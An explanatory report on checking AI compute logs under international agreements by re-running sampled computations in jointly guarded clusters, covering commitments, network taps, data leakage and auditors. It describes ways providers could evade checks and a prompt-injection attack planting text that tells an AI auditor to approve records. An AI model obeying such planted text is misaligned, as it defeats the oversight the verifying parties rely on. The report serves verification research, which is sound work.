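# Checking AI compute logs under international agreements by re-running sampled computations in trusted clusters

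## The problem and the proposal

Re-execution is a proposed method for checking, under an international agreement, what a state or company has done with its AI chips. The operator logs the computations the chips perform. A small set of computers guarded by both sides later repeats a random sample of those computations, and the inspecting side learns whether the results match the log. Researchers have worked out designs and tested some of the parts, but the method as a whole is still at the research stage.

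The provider is the company or state that operates the AI chips and declares what it used them for. The verifier is the foreign state or international body that checks those declarations. (Most of the research literature writes "Prover" and "Verifier", terms from computer security.)

### Why a state would want to check

The AI models discussed here consist mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers, together with code that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for months. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints. Inference is the use of a trained model to answer users'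 prompts, with the weights held fixed. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so counting the chips in a building reveals very little about how they are being used.

Suppose two rival states agree to deploy powerful new models widely only after testing whether those models would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, explains why such a promise is fragile without verification. A state that is careful while its rival is not may weaken its own AI industry and still face hazards from the rival's systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that grave threats can push even rivals into deep and fairly quick cooperation, but they think states might still cooperate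 only if each could verify the other's compliance.

Verification could also help with export controls. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, and the restrictions affect harmless uses as well as the military uses they target. Baker and colleagues argue that if the exporting state could reliably check what a buyer did with the chips, it could in principle sell more of them and still meet its security aims.

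States might want to verify many different rules, such as mandatory tests, a halt to the development of a particular model, limits on models specialised for military work, or a duty to share access to one's best model. But Baker and colleagues point out that much of the verification problem is the same in each case. Someone has to establish which models, data and code the chips actually ran, so that the agreed tests can be applied to the right ones.

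Testing a rival's public AI products would not establish this. A large disinformation operation or an in-house research model has no public interface to test. A dishonest provider might recognise the inspectors' queries and answer them with a tamer model. A rule may also concern how a model was developed, which inspectors cannot determine from its answers. Monitoring data centres from outside has problems too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider using signs such as power consumption to sort chip activity into permitted and forbidden kinds. They think this is likely to be difficult because they assume that a state with ample resources is trying to defeat the check.

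That leaves the provider's own records. The verifier cannot simply trust them, because a provider that is breaking the agreement has a strong reason to falsify them. The provider also cannot simply let the verifier read them, because a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the computation has to include the weights, the code, the training data or the users' prompts. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model. Baker and colleagues note that states have historically required, as a political condition of international verification, that it not leak information in ways that create serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, that it not leak trade secrets. AI companies hold an unusual amount of both security-sensitive information and trade secrets.

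### The method in outline

Re-execution is an attempt to get a trustworthy answer out of records that the verifier never sees. In its simplest form it runs like this:

1. The provider logs its computations as they happen. For each one it stores the inputs, the outputs and the settings that someone would need to repeat it.
2. The provider commits to the records. It sends the verifier a cryptographic hash of them, a short string calculated from the data. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the records, but any later change to a record, however small, would produce a different string.
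3. The verifier draws a random sample of log entries.
4. The provider brings the sampled records into the trusted cluster, the small set of computers that both sides have secured. The cluster hashes the records again and compares the result with the commitment.
5. The cluster re-runs the computations.
6. The cluster compares the new results with the logged ones. Two honest runs of the same calculation can differ slightly, so the two sides agree in advance on a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match.
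7. An agreed result leaves the cluster, for example "match" or "mismatch", and nothing else does.

The provider commits to its records before it learns which entries will be re-run, so a re-run has to be able to reproduce every entry. If the provider knew the sample first, it could keep honest records for only those entries and invent the rest.

Suppose a provider has promised to train no new frontier model this year but secretly uses a third of its chips to train one. It could cover the missing hours by logging customer queries that never ran, with invented answers. When the cluster runs one of those queries through the declared model, the answer will almost certainly differ from the logged one, and the commitment stops the provider from substituting a better forgery after the draw. If a third of the entries are false, ten random draws have a less than 2% chance of missing them all. The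 cluster can therefore be small, because it needs to repeat only a small fraction of the work.

The same provider could also leave the hours of forbidden training out of the log. Every entry would then be true and every re-run would match, even though the training continued. Re-execution cannot detect computation that was never logged, so a verifier needs other means to find it.

A match shows that the recorded inputs, code and weights produce the recorded outputs, but it does not by itself show that the provider's chips spent the declared hours producing them. A provider could exploit this gap with a forged record, an entry constructed to pass re-execution although the chips did not do the claimed computation. Baker and colleagues list tests for detecting code and data built for this purpose among the open research problems, so a working scheme would have to add a good deal to the basic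 sequence above.

Both sides must also trust the cluster before the first re-run. The provider must believe that its secrets cannot leave the cluster, and the verifier must believe that the cluster really ran the computation and did not just report a match. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that satisfies everyone on these points "a tall order".

### Four verification tasks

Baker and colleagues set out what a complete verification regime has to establish. They started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses for its own work, and they arrived at four tasks:

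1. Verify that declared work is accurate: the provider trained its models, and generated their outputs, in the way it claims.
2. Verify that declared work obeys the rules: the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a passing score on a safety test.
3. Verify that known data centres do nothing undeclared.
4. Verify that no data centres are hidden, and that nobody has put together a large, scattered collection of chips that could serve the same purpose.

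If all four claims hold, the provider cannot have used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the agreement. If one is easy to fake, the other three are worth much less, because a provider that wants to minimise its risk of being caught will cheat wherever detection is least likely. The chance of detection for the whole regime is therefore roughly the chance at its weakest point. Baker and colleagues mention an exception, in which a provider spreads a violation thinly by using some unaccounted hours in a declared data centre and some in a secret one.

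Re-execution accomplishes the first task. It does not accomplish the second, but it makes the results meaningful, because a safety test of a model is of little use to a verifier who cannot tell whether the provider deployed that model. Re-execution also helps with the third task. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier confirm that the registry is correct, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This argument works only if the registered computations really happened, and partial re-running is one of the ways Scher and Thiergart suggest to confirm that. Re-execution does not help with the fourth task, because a hidden data centre submits no log.

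Baker and colleagues also restrict the framework to large-scale computation, meaning what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Below that level, a verifier who relies on random samples and approximate measurements may be unable to tell a small violation from statistical noise. A rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data would be within scope, but a rule about every item might not be, because a provider could break it with very little computation. They present this limit partly as an advantage, since it keeps inspectors away from smaller businesses and home computers. They also concede that a frontier model might not need to run at large scale to be dangerous, which seems to me more important than the advantage.

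The first task can also be done in other ways. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks if fully built: security features inside the AI chips; network taps, which copy or hash the data passing through the cables between chips; physical sensors such as power meters, combined with re-execution; whistleblower programmes; interviews with staff; and intelligence gathering by state agencies. Chip features would give the clearest view of what the hardware did, but a state might have to replace chips that lack them. Sensors and re-execution could work with data centres' existing chips, but the two sides would probably have to build separate trusted clusters and solve open technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start first, but how well they work depends on how many people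 a violation needs and how loyal those people are.

These assessments are judgements about designs, based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis. Baker and colleagues say they could outline a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded a year earlier that most of the approaches they surveyed need years of development, although physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology.

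### Origins and political standing

The idea of checking a computation by re-running parts of it is older than the treaty proposal. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model, for instance in a dispute over ownership. The developer keeps checkpoints, and a checker repeats some of the training between them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted this method to enforce rules on large training runs. His proposal combines chips that occasionally save traces of the weights they hold, training records that inspectors can test against those traces, and monitoring of the chip supply chain. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, included partial re-running in compute accounting and considered how it might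 support an agreement between the United States and China. Baker and colleagues extended the approach from training to large-scale inference, which required them to address outputs that are hard to reproduce exactly and the storage of sensitive user data. They also proposed further tests for forged records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) started with several possible agreements and analysed how the parties could verify each one.

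No AI agreement in force appears to require checks of this kind. The United States and China announced a dialogue in September 2026 and have so far agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the American account of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, the two sides also shared the view that humans should always take part in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

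## What the log contains and how the provider is bound to it

A log entry has to hold enough information for someone who took no part in the original work to repeat it. For training, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls such a record a training transcript. It consists of:

- the training code and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses, such as how strongly each batch of examples adjusts the weights;
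- the training data, in the exact order in which the chips processed it;
- the random seeds (training programs make many random choices, and a program that starts from the same seed makes the same choices again);
- checkpoints, saved at regular intervals. Some training methods also keep a running state based on past adjustments, and the checkpoints have to include it.

The trusted cluster re-runs a sample of training segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. Other protocols require more detailed logs. *OVIG* (2026), a blockchain-based scheme for checking training, also records the learning-rate schedule and the numerical precision of the calculations. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer records how it rounded intermediate results in a file that the auditor reads while repeating the run.

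A provider could stay under a limit on the size of a training run by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one ended with. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring the provider to generate the starting weights of every run from a short seed with a publicly known generator. The cluster can then regenerate them and confirm that the run started from untrained weights.

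An inference entry holds the prompt, the output and the exact version of the model. It also needs the sampling seed, because a language model usually picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds three items that can change how intermediate results are rounded: the batch composition (which prompts the chips processed together), the versions of the kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip) and the parallel layout (how the provider split the model across chips). Baker and colleagues add that the provider would have to avoid random numbers drawn from physical noise, since nobody can replay those.

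### Hashes and Merkle trees

A provider with a billion log entries could send the verifier a billion hashes, but a Merkle tree lets it commit to all of them with one. Take a log of four entries, E1 to E4. Write H for the hash function and "+" for placing two strings end to end. The provider calculates:

- h1 = H(E1), h2 = H(E2), h3 = H(E3), h4 = H(E4)
- h12 = H(h1 + h2) and h34 = H(h3 + h4)
- R = H(h12 + h34)

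R is the root of the tree, and the provider sends the verifier only R and the number of entries. If the draw later selects the third entry, the provider brings E3 into the cluster with two hashes, h4 and h12. The cluster hashes E3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and checks that the result equals R. The other three entries do not have to enter the cluster. If the provider had altered a single digit of E3, the calculation would produce a different root. The position of each hash in the calculation also fixes the position of the entry, so the provider cannot present E1 when the draw calls for E3. The number of accompanying hashes grows slowly with the size of the log, reaching about 30 for a billion entries.

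*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a cryptographic commitment must have. It must be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages, and hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the message. A plain hash is binding, but it does not hide a message that someone can guess. If an entry can only be "yes" or "no", the verifier can hash both words and see which hash matches. The usual fix is to mix a random number into the record before hashing it. The provider keeps that number and reveals it when opening the record.

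A provider that logs continuously can also chain its entries. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging AI agents' actions, each record includes the hash of the previous record, and the operator periodically seals a Merkle root with a timestamp. Removing or inserting a record afterwards would change every later hash.

These measures protect the log from later changes but do not ensure that it is accurate. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which builds a training ledger from the same parts, states that its checks do not establish that the training computation ran correctly. A provider can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, and telling them apart requires re-running the computation.

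Hashes also cannot show how close two results are. An honest re-run that differs from the original only in the last decimal place has a completely different hash, so the cluster needs the logged result itself to apply the tolerance. *Training Witnesses* (2026) tries to narrow this gap. Its trainer commits to the weights, the data and the optimizer's state at every training step. For the weights, it uses a fingerprint that a later checker can compare geometrically with a checkpoint, not only check for an exact match.

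### Commit first, sample afterwards

A provider that knew in advance which entries would be re-run could invent all the others without being caught. If the provider instead has to hand over R before the draw, and only E2 in the toy log is true, a single re-run has a three in four chance of checking an invented entry.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the training of deep learning models, applies this order to one training run. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist training the model hashes that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. A random number that did not exist when the root was published, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, then determines which segments will be checked. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the others, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of checkpoints plus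 the segments selected so far.

Deleting the rest saves space, but it would prevent a treaty verifier from checking the deleted records for fraud with tests developed later. Shavit points out that the provider has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will apply, and that a verifier could build up a secret collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods.

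Two rival states also have to agree on where the random number comes from. The provider obviously cannot choose the sample. A verifier that chose freely could aim every check at the work it suspects is most sensitive, which the provider may not accept. Both sides can instead produce the number together:

1. Each side secretly picks a random number and sends the other side a commitment to it.
2. Once both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its number, and each checks the other's number against the commitment.
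3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

The four entries of the toy log are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the provider picked 10 and the verifier picked 11, the combination is 01, and the cluster re-runs the second entry. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random. Without the commitments in the first step, the side that revealed last could choose its number to steer the result. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer than two bits, since anyone can hash four possibilities and see which one matches the commitment.

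The side that reveals second still sees the outcome first, and if it dislikes the outcome, it can claim a malfunction and refuse to reveal. An agreement would have to count such a refusal as a failed check. Shavit treats non-cooperation in general this way and compares it to refusing a financial audit.

The verifier can make targeted checks as well as checking jointly drawn samples. In Shavit's procedure, the provider may have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the verifier can pick out segments that look odd.

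### The provider's word and the chip's memory

In the scheme described so far, the provider calculates the hashes itself, so it can falsify the log before it commits. A provider that submits a root every midnight has all day to make up that day's customer queries. More frequent commitments leave less time for this. Baker and colleagues also suggest making the outputs depend on a value that the verifier supplies, for example by changing the sampling seed. The provider must then have produced the outputs after it received the value and before it made the commitment.

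For training, Shavit proposes that the provider commit to its hyperparameters and ordered training data before the run starts. The provider does not yet know what weights the run will produce, so it cannot work backwards from the finished model to a harmless-looking history. He sees no obvious way to extend this to online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data during the run, so the provider has no complete dataset to commit to at the start. This is a serious gap for a scheme aimed at frontier models, because reinforcement learning is now a large part of how companies train them.

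Shavit's main proposal takes some of the evidence from the chips themselves. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, interrupts the work, hashes the shard and copies it to storage that the provider controls. The chip either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a provider that knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each snapshot. Shavit's worked examples assume one snapshot per chip every ten days.

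Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the provider has to produce the matching shard and a training transcript that leads to it. The cluster re-runs a segment of the transcript and checks that the corresponding slice of the new weights lies within the tolerance of the shard. This limits the provider's ability to invent a training run, because any history it presents has to lead to the numbers that were in the chip's memory when the hash was recorded. A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it plausible, though he does not claim to have proved it, that a provider would find it very hard to construct a second, false history that ends in the same numbers. Without the rule about starting weights, the provider could pass off any snapshot as the random starting point of a run that had not begun.

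Snapshots have practical problems:

- The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places.
- The same chips also run climate models and other work that has no weights, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which chips may skip the snapshots. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt for now.
- Owners can tamper with chips in their possession. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of them physically for damage, on the assumption that most hardware attacks leave marks.
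- A chipmaker could collude with its own government and sign firmware with a hidden way to switch the logging off.
- Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts verification mechanisms by feasibility, classifies this approach as "requires R&D". Even if it worked, a snapshot of the weights would show which model a chip had loaded for inference, but not which prompts the chip processed or what it produced.

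### Hashing the traffic at the data centre's boundary

Prompts and answers do cross a wire, and Cankaya and colleagues propose to hash them there. Their device is a network tap that sits on every link between the AI chips and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. Customers' prompts arrive encrypted, and the data centre decrypts them at its entrance. The device sits just behind that point and handles the readable traffic. (If the internal links are encrypted too, it hashes the encrypted traffic, and the provider stores the keys for later.)
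2. The provider and the verifier each supply a number generator. The two generators produce shared random numbers in advance, by the commit, reveal and combine procedure described above.
3. The device cleans the header of each packet, the part that carries addresses and other technical fields. Someone could hide a message in these fields. Choosing between two port numbers transmits one bit per connection, which at 1,000 connections a second comes to about 10 megabytes a day. The device overwrites such fields with the shared random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right customer.
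4. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
5. A processor that the verifier relies on hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
6. A passive splitter, an optical part with no electronics in it, gives the provider a copy of everything on that fibre. The provider recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving. It also controls the timing at which the hashes go out, and the verifier uses a second splitter to check that the provider has not altered them on the way.

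The design's most attractive feature is that neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden functions against a highly capable adversary. Two rival states could inspect a splitter much more easily than a chip.

When the verifier picks one of its stored hashes, the provider must supply the data needed to reproduce it. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers of 120 and 70 tokens leave one after the other. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The provider looks this up in its own table and brings both prompts and both answers into the cluster, which rebuilds the exact stream of 150 packets and hashes it. The number of packets per hash is a compromise, because one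 hash per packet would give the verifier an enormous number of hashes to store, and one hash per month would force the cluster to repeat a month of work to check it.

Hashing tokens in very small groups would also expose the provider's data. If a hash covered a single token and the verifier knew the rest of the packet, it could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could make about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month, enough to recover almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or a hash over many packets at once.

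With such a tap in place, the provider cannot fabricate the day's traffic afterwards, because every logged answer has to match something that crossed the wire at the time. It could still send invented answers to accomplices who pose as customers. The hashes would then match real traffic, and only a re-run would reveal that the declared model never gave those answers. The tap also records very little about training, most of which happens inside the data centre. Taps on the internal cables could in principle cover it, but the volume of data would be hard to store. By Baker and colleagues' figures, a tap that stored everything from a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

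Cankaya and colleagues say that the whole device has not yet been validated empirically. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They argue that the device is feasible because similar parts already exist. Stock exchanges use taps that timestamp every trade, and other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They also assume that data can leave the building only through the tapped links, so someone else would have to rule out hidden radio links or signals sent through the power lines.

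### Keeping users' prompts

Re-execution requires the original record, not just its hash. Developers have their own reasons to keep training data, but customers may object to having their prompts kept. Prompts can contain medical details or a government's classified material, and some AI companies let customers opt for "zero data retention". Storing prompts costs much less than processing them, so the objection is mainly about confidentiality. Baker and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk, which a verification scheme could combine.

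Baker and colleagues suggest that the provider could delete the data after a short time, perhaps days, if the checks have found no discrepancy. They name no drawbacks, but the cluster would have to finish its re-runs within that time, and there would be no data left to check if a suspicion arose a month later. They also suggest encrypting the data or storing it in its owner's country, which makes a leak less likely, though the data would still exist.

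Customers could keep their own prompts and hand them over when a sampled computation requires them. Baker and colleagues think this would suit larger organisations best. The verifier would then depend on customers, who are not bound by either side's promises, and it could not easily tell a customer who lost a file from one who was helping the provider hide something.

Baker and colleagues consider an exemption for small users, who would tell the verifier that their use complied with the rules, and nobody would store anything. A large violation would then need an implausible number of accomplices, provided that someone checks a sample of these users to confirm that they are small. But a small user might not notice if a somewhat smaller model than the declared one answered its prompts. The provider could then report the computation of the declared model, run the smaller one, and use the difference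 for something else, which would undermine compute accounting.

The remaining option is to store only a random sample. In one version, the provider keeps an entry only if its hash falls within a certain range. But a provider could make tiny changes to an image in a prompt, or to the scores from which the model picks its next token, to control whether the hash falls within that range. Exact re-execution would expose the larger changes, but some changes to an input don't affect the output. Baker and colleagues consider it more feasible for the verifier to draw from the hashes without seeing the data and tell the provider which entries to keep. But if the verifier draws while the work is still running, the provider can adapt to the draws. It might pad its log with copies of one query and stop as soon as the verifier draws one of them, so that the sample never contains two. Drawing only after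 a batch of entries has closed, as *SciCheck* does with epochs, would make this harder.

Exemptions and deletions also conflict with the need to record batches. Chips process many users' prompts together, and when an output depends on the rest of its batch, Baker and colleagues propose re-running the whole batch. If the provider has deleted an exempt customer's prompt, the cluster may be unable to reproduce the outputs for the other customers in that batch. A provider might therefore have to process exempt customers' prompts in separate batches.

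## Protecting the provider's secrets in the cluster

For each entry drawn, the provider has to bring the full record, usually including the model's weights, into the trusted cluster. The verifier has no reason to trust a verdict from machines the provider supplied, so it will want to read the record on its own machines. The provider therefore has to let a rival's computers process its most valuable secrets and still be confident that the secrets will not leak.

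### Dividing control of the room

Baker and colleagues propose splitting physical control between the verifier and the provider. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the chips and other computing equipment. The provider controls the "outer room" around the equipment. It decides which cables pass through the walls, and it can enclose the room in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks electromagnetic waves. Its guards check everyone who leaves, so that no operator takes out a storage device. Its staff also watch the operators at work and make sure that the screens show only what they should.

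Under this arrangement, the provider does not have to find out what is inside the verifier's chips. A chip might contain a hidden function for copying weights, but the copy is useless to the verifier if it cannot leave the room. This simplifies the problem a great deal. For monitoring devices inside the provider's own data centres, Baker and colleagues expect the provider to scan the devices, take a random sample of them apart and oversee their manufacture. They think the same inspection would be harder for chips complex enough to analyse the data. (The verifier has the opposite worry, that someone has tampered with its machines, and needs other safeguards against that.)

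The cluster is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The verifier's request and electricity still have to get in, and the verdict has to get out. In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya designs the two data links, one for the request and one for the verdict, in some detail, using the same simple optical parts as the network tap described earlier.

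### One model's passage through the cluster

Suppose the draw selects a customer's query to an unreleased model whose weights take up one terabyte. Combining the guarded room with Cankaya's links gives the following sequence:

1. The verifier sends in the hash of the selected entry through a data diode, a part that lets light pass in only one direction. The sending device has no receiver and the receiving device has no laser. The provider also watches the fibre on both sides of the diode, where no light should ever travel backwards.
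2. The provider feeds in the full record. Splitters copy it to several separate sets of machines, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
3. Each set checks the record against the commitment and re-runs the query.
4. The sets compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves.
5. An agreed verdict goes out through a gateway that the provider controls. The gateway turns the light signal into an electrical one and then back into light, which destroys any message hidden in the light itself. As with the tap, the provider also sets the timing, and the verifier checks a returned copy for changes.
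6. The provider makes sure that the machines have deleted the model.

Deletion is hard to prove, because a rigged machine could report that it had deleted a file and still keep it. Cankaya describes a test in which the tester fills the machine's entire memory with incompressible random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a deadline. A machine that had secretly kept the model would not have room for all the random data. If the model took up a twentieth of the memory, about one request in twenty would fail, and a hundred requests would almost certainly expose it. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole group of AI chips, and hours for their built-in disks. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments on the test.

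The test works much less well for small secrets. A 32-byte encryption key takes up so little memory that random requests would practically never hit the bytes it occupies. Flash storage may also have spare capacity that nobody can erase from outside, a problem that Cankaya leaves open. It is safest for the provider to assume that the machines still hold some secret data and never let them out of the room. A broken disk would have to stay there or go into a shredder.

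Secrets could also leak through the power supply, because a machine can vary how much electricity it draws and someone further along the line could read the variations as a signal. Cankaya ranks power lines and radio as the highest-bandwidth side channels, meaning physical routes that let information out but were not built to do so. In the provider's main data centre, a side channel of a few bits a second hardly matters, because nobody could use it to run a large secret project. The cluster has to meet a much stricter standard, because the verifier programmed machines inside it and wants the secrets it holds. But the cluster could be as small as three server racks, so the provider can take precautions there that would be impractical for a whole data centre. Cankaya has not yet settled how to supply the racks with power securely, how to install each side's equipment, or which device should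 feed in the data.

### How much a verdict can carry

Suppose the walls, filters and guards all work, but the verifier's intelligence service has rigged its machines. The machines can then communicate only through the official output. If that output is a yes or a no, it carries at most one bit. To send a secret, the machines would have to falsify verdicts, reporting "match" for a 0 and "mismatch" for a 1.

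A longer output gives them more room. Take a cluster that re-runs 1,000 log entries every day for a year, and assume for now that nobody checks whether the verdicts are right:

| What leaves the cluster | The most it can carry in a year |
|---|---|
| One verdict a day on all 1,000 entries, at a fixed time | 365 bits (46 bytes) |
| One verdict a day, at any second the machine chooses | about 6,350 bits (800 bytes) |
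| A separate verdict on each entry | 365,000 bits (46 kilobytes) |
| A one-megabyte report a day | 365 megabytes |

The second row shows why the provider has to control the timing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so choosing one of them conveys about 16 bits, far more than the verdict itself.

The weights are safe at these rates, because sending one terabyte would take about 22 million years through separate verdicts and about 2,700 years even through the daily megabyte. Baker and colleagues make the same point more generally by contrasting one bit with the terabytes that large models or full datasets may need. They also warn about outputs of intermediate size, because a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training or user data.

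Some secrets are shorter still, such as encryption keys, which are commonly 256 bits long. One falsified verdict a day could leak such a key in less than nine months. A verifier that already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then read them. The verifier could also learn from a single bit whether, for example, the sampled prompts mention a particular weapons programme. Leaks of even a few bits can therefore matter, which supports Cankaya's view that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier.

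The provider can close most of this channel by working out the correct verdict itself. Baker and colleagues note that a provider that knows which tests the verifier will run may be able to predict some of the output and look for anything unexpected. In Cankaya's design, the provider's own machines repeat the computation, and a falsified verdict never leaves the cluster because the machines' results don't match.

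However, the verifier does notice when no verdict arrives. A rigged machine can therefore signal to the verifier by returning a wrong result, so that the comparison fails and no verdict is sent. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to allow before treating them as suspicious.

That count is right for a single check but too low for a year of them, because the machine can also send information by choosing which checks to spoil. If the budget allows three faults in 365 daily verdicts, there are about 8.1 million possible patterns of failure (including no failures), enough to carry about 23 bits. With 1,000 verdicts a day, the same three faults could carry about 53 bits. A budget of zero would be hard to meet, since honest machines also fail.

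Issuing fewer verdicts would reduce the leak. One verdict a month on 30,000 entries could leak at most 12 bits a year through deliberate faults. However, the verifier would wait up to a month to learn of a mismatch, and a bare "mismatch" would not identify the false entry. Cankaya suggests that the cluster could then point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier already holds those hashes, so identifying one of the 30,000 entries would reveal only about 15 bits, and only when something had gone wrong.

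### Fixed tests, human auditors and AI auditors

A simple program can re-run an entry and compare the two results. Other checks need more judgement, such as deciding whether code hides a second purpose or whether a model's answers show that someone used it for a forbidden task. Baker and colleagues consider three kinds of auditor for this work.

Fixed tests are programs specified completely in advance. They can take no information out of the cluster beyond their agreed output, and the provider can read them before they run. But they detect only the problems their designers thought of, and a provider that has read them can look for ways around them. Baker and colleagues suggest rules on how the provider formats its records would make such tests easier to write. They also think the best approach may be to publish some test details and keep others secret.

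Secret tests are riskier for the provider because it can no longer predict the verdict. A program that supposedly measures a model's safety might actually search the prompts for a minister's name. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a design that lets the verifier keep its tests secret. They call for research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what its owner claims and nothing else, but they accept that such methods may never be perfect. Restricting each test's output to one bit would still limit what it could leak, although the verifier would choose which bit.

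Human auditors can write and run a new test when something looks odd, which makes them much harder to prepare for. But an expert who couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights could still easily remember a new training technique that fits into a paragraph. Baker and colleagues propose keeping auditors away from the data and giving them only small amounts of intermediate results. At the extreme, the two sides could physically isolate auditors who volunteered for it. The isolation would presumably have to last until the secrets had lost their value, and few experts may want the job.

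An AI auditor could also follow leads, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI agents might become good enough for this, but they could not say when. Cankaya cites two early examples. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector on the AI model Claude. In their demonstration, it used measurements such as chips' power use, memory use and temperature to judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. In *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer can reveal at most two bits, so a thousand answers could reveal at most 250 bytes.

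The provider could try to deceive an AI auditor by planting text in the records that instructs it to approve them (prompt injection). Cankaya lists resistance to this attack as an unsolved problem. Using AI auditors also makes it harder to apply a rule that several sets of machines must agree before anything leaves the cluster. Two different auditors could reasonably disagree about a borderline case, and each disagreement would use up part of the fault budget. Running the same auditor with the same random seed on every set would avoid this, but an attack that fooled one copy would then fool all of them.

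Baker and colleagues rank the options by how much information the auditors receive, from a single yes or no up to unlimited intermediate results. An agreement could start with fixed tests that reveal little for routine checks, and define in advance when auditors may see more.

### Where the cluster stands and who runs it

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, to run sensitive computations whose data neither side can see. The provider would send its records there, and the verifier would send its secret tests. Both would receive the results and could confirm that the facility then deleted the sensitive data. The parties could build several centres in different countries, so that a second one could repeat a check if they disputed the first result.

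This design uses confidential computing inside the neutral data centre. These chip features shield data from the machine's own operator and let outsiders confirm which program is running. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Harack and colleagues themselves call for research into whether such features would withstand extremely sophisticated attacks. A chip flaw matters less to the provider in the room with divided control, because a thief would still have to get the secrets past the walls and guards.

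Using a neutral site also means moving the weights off the provider's premises, and probably out of its country. Harack and colleagues discuss encrypting data with keys from both sides, so that neither side could read a copy alone. But the verifier would already hold one key and, as calculated above, would need to smuggle out very little data to get the other.

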